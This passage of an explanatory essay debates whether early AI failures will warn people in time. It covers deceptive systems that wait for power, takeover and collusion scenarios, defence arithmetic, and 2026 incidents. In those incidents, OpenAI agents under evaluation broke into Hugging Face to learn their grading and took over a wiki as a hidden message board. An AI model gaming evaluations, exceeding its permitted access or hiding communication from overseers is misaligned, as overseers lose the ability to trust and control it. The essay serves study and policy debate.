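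This works only if the system misbehaves during the early tests. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a system's internals and because AI makes deception easier to detect.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always respond in time. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks, then quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. On this view, years of good behaviour with a few minor incidents would not be reassuring.

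An incident in 2026 provides some evidence that imperfection can help overseers. Hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, count this as support for their view that dangers will emerge gradually. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces".

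That supports the early-exposure argument, but the evidence is subject to selection bias. It includes agents that hid badly but would leave out any that hid well, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

The break-in also happened during an evaluation, when a dangerous system's failures are supposed to be harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

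### Repairing systems before the stakes rise

Once people have seen a failure, they may be able to prevent the next one. Kraus describes developers using each generation of AI systems to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that does nothing for their survival. Kraus answers that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check on it, or introduced clever test cases.

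Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They say that expecting safety methods to carry over is like expecting a spacecraft tested only on Earth to survive near Mars. Kraus finds it unclear why they expect such a sharp difference between the two. They may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as human intelligence pulled far ahead of chimpanzees'. If progress is smoother, developers should learn something useful from each generation about the next.

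Even without a jump, a repair may be too narrow. KataGo's developers trained it against known attacks, but researchers found new ones.

Kraus also thinks the book underestimates how much people will notice on the way to superintelligence. In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing. The world has no meaningful AI regulation, and when intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. The Hugging Face break-in partly tested this picture. By early November 2026, several US authorities were investigating it, and people knew that AI agents had carried it out. The public noticed more than it does in the story, but OpenAI had still failed to contain its agents.

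### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools. Fuzzing tools look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, applies the idea to an extreme case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030, mostly with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories,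 the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He thinks that would be enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

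He doesn't expect people to win such a conflict cleanly. He argues that an AI that already held a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack was likely to fail even in part. Its fallibility would then protect people by making it cautious, but only if it judged its chances correctly and had something to lose. An overconfident system might attack anyway and do terrible damage before it failed.

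The arithmetic of the 20-step plan also applies to places. An attack that must succeed in 20 separately defended regions, with an independent 95% chance in each, succeeds everywhere only 36% of the time. Two of Buterin's preconditions for a successful defence help keep those chances independent. Local authorities must run physical security without all being under the AI's control, and the AI must not be able to hack every region's defences at once. If all 20 regions bought their defences from one supplier, a single flaw might open them all. His third precondition is that the AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

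Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power among AI systems would help if their goals differed from people's and they cooperated with each other. The outcome would then depend on how many AI systems there were and what resources they had, compared with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI agents to collude, since people would not know how to steer any of them well enough to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they expect, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Defensive AI systems can make mistakes and still be useful, as long as they do not all fail together.

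Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, and that his arguments are stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan have become more worried about cyberattacks. In September 2026 they said better agents could plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence, and admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in this field. They remain uncertain about the outcome but want people to strengthen defences urgently.

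### When an error works as a warning

An error can help prevent later harm only if people notice it, survive it, learn something from it that applies to later systems, and act on what they learn.

The first condition already fails sometimes. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. A company can repair a fault that only its own staff have seen, but outsiders cannot check the repair or look for the same fault elsewhere.

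The harm from the 2026 incidents was relatively small, so people could recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe cases in which the first failure might be too large to recover from. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device, for example, could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also observe that the United States prefers to regulate only after harm or a market failure has occurred. That policy works only if the country can recover from the first serious failure.

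It is less clear what the incidents show about future systems. Kapoor and Narayanan report that people who work on AI safety mostly see an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity specialists mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but say that more capable agents will require better ones. They were less cautious in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

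Lessons from today's failures also become less useful if AI changes abruptly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a gradual start gives people time to learn from errors but does not guarantee that later systems will fail in the same ways.

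Government bodies and AI companies have both acted since the break-in. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also backed a proposed law that would require independent verification.

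Whether this action prevents the next failure depends partly on the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who blame "rogue" agents may overlook the decisions of the managers who set up the test. Singh likewise argues that treating the agents' autonomy as the cause hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. An inquiry that looked only at the model might improve its behavior without making the testing any more careful.

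According to Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, AI companies have moved fastest on containment, quickly locking down their agents after the summer's incidents. Verma argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The 20-step plan shows why detection matters. If tighter containment lowers the success rate of each step from 95% to 90%, a single try at the plan succeeds only 12% of the time. But at least one of five unnoticed tries succeeds 48% of the time, which is higher than the 36% for a single try before containment was tightened.
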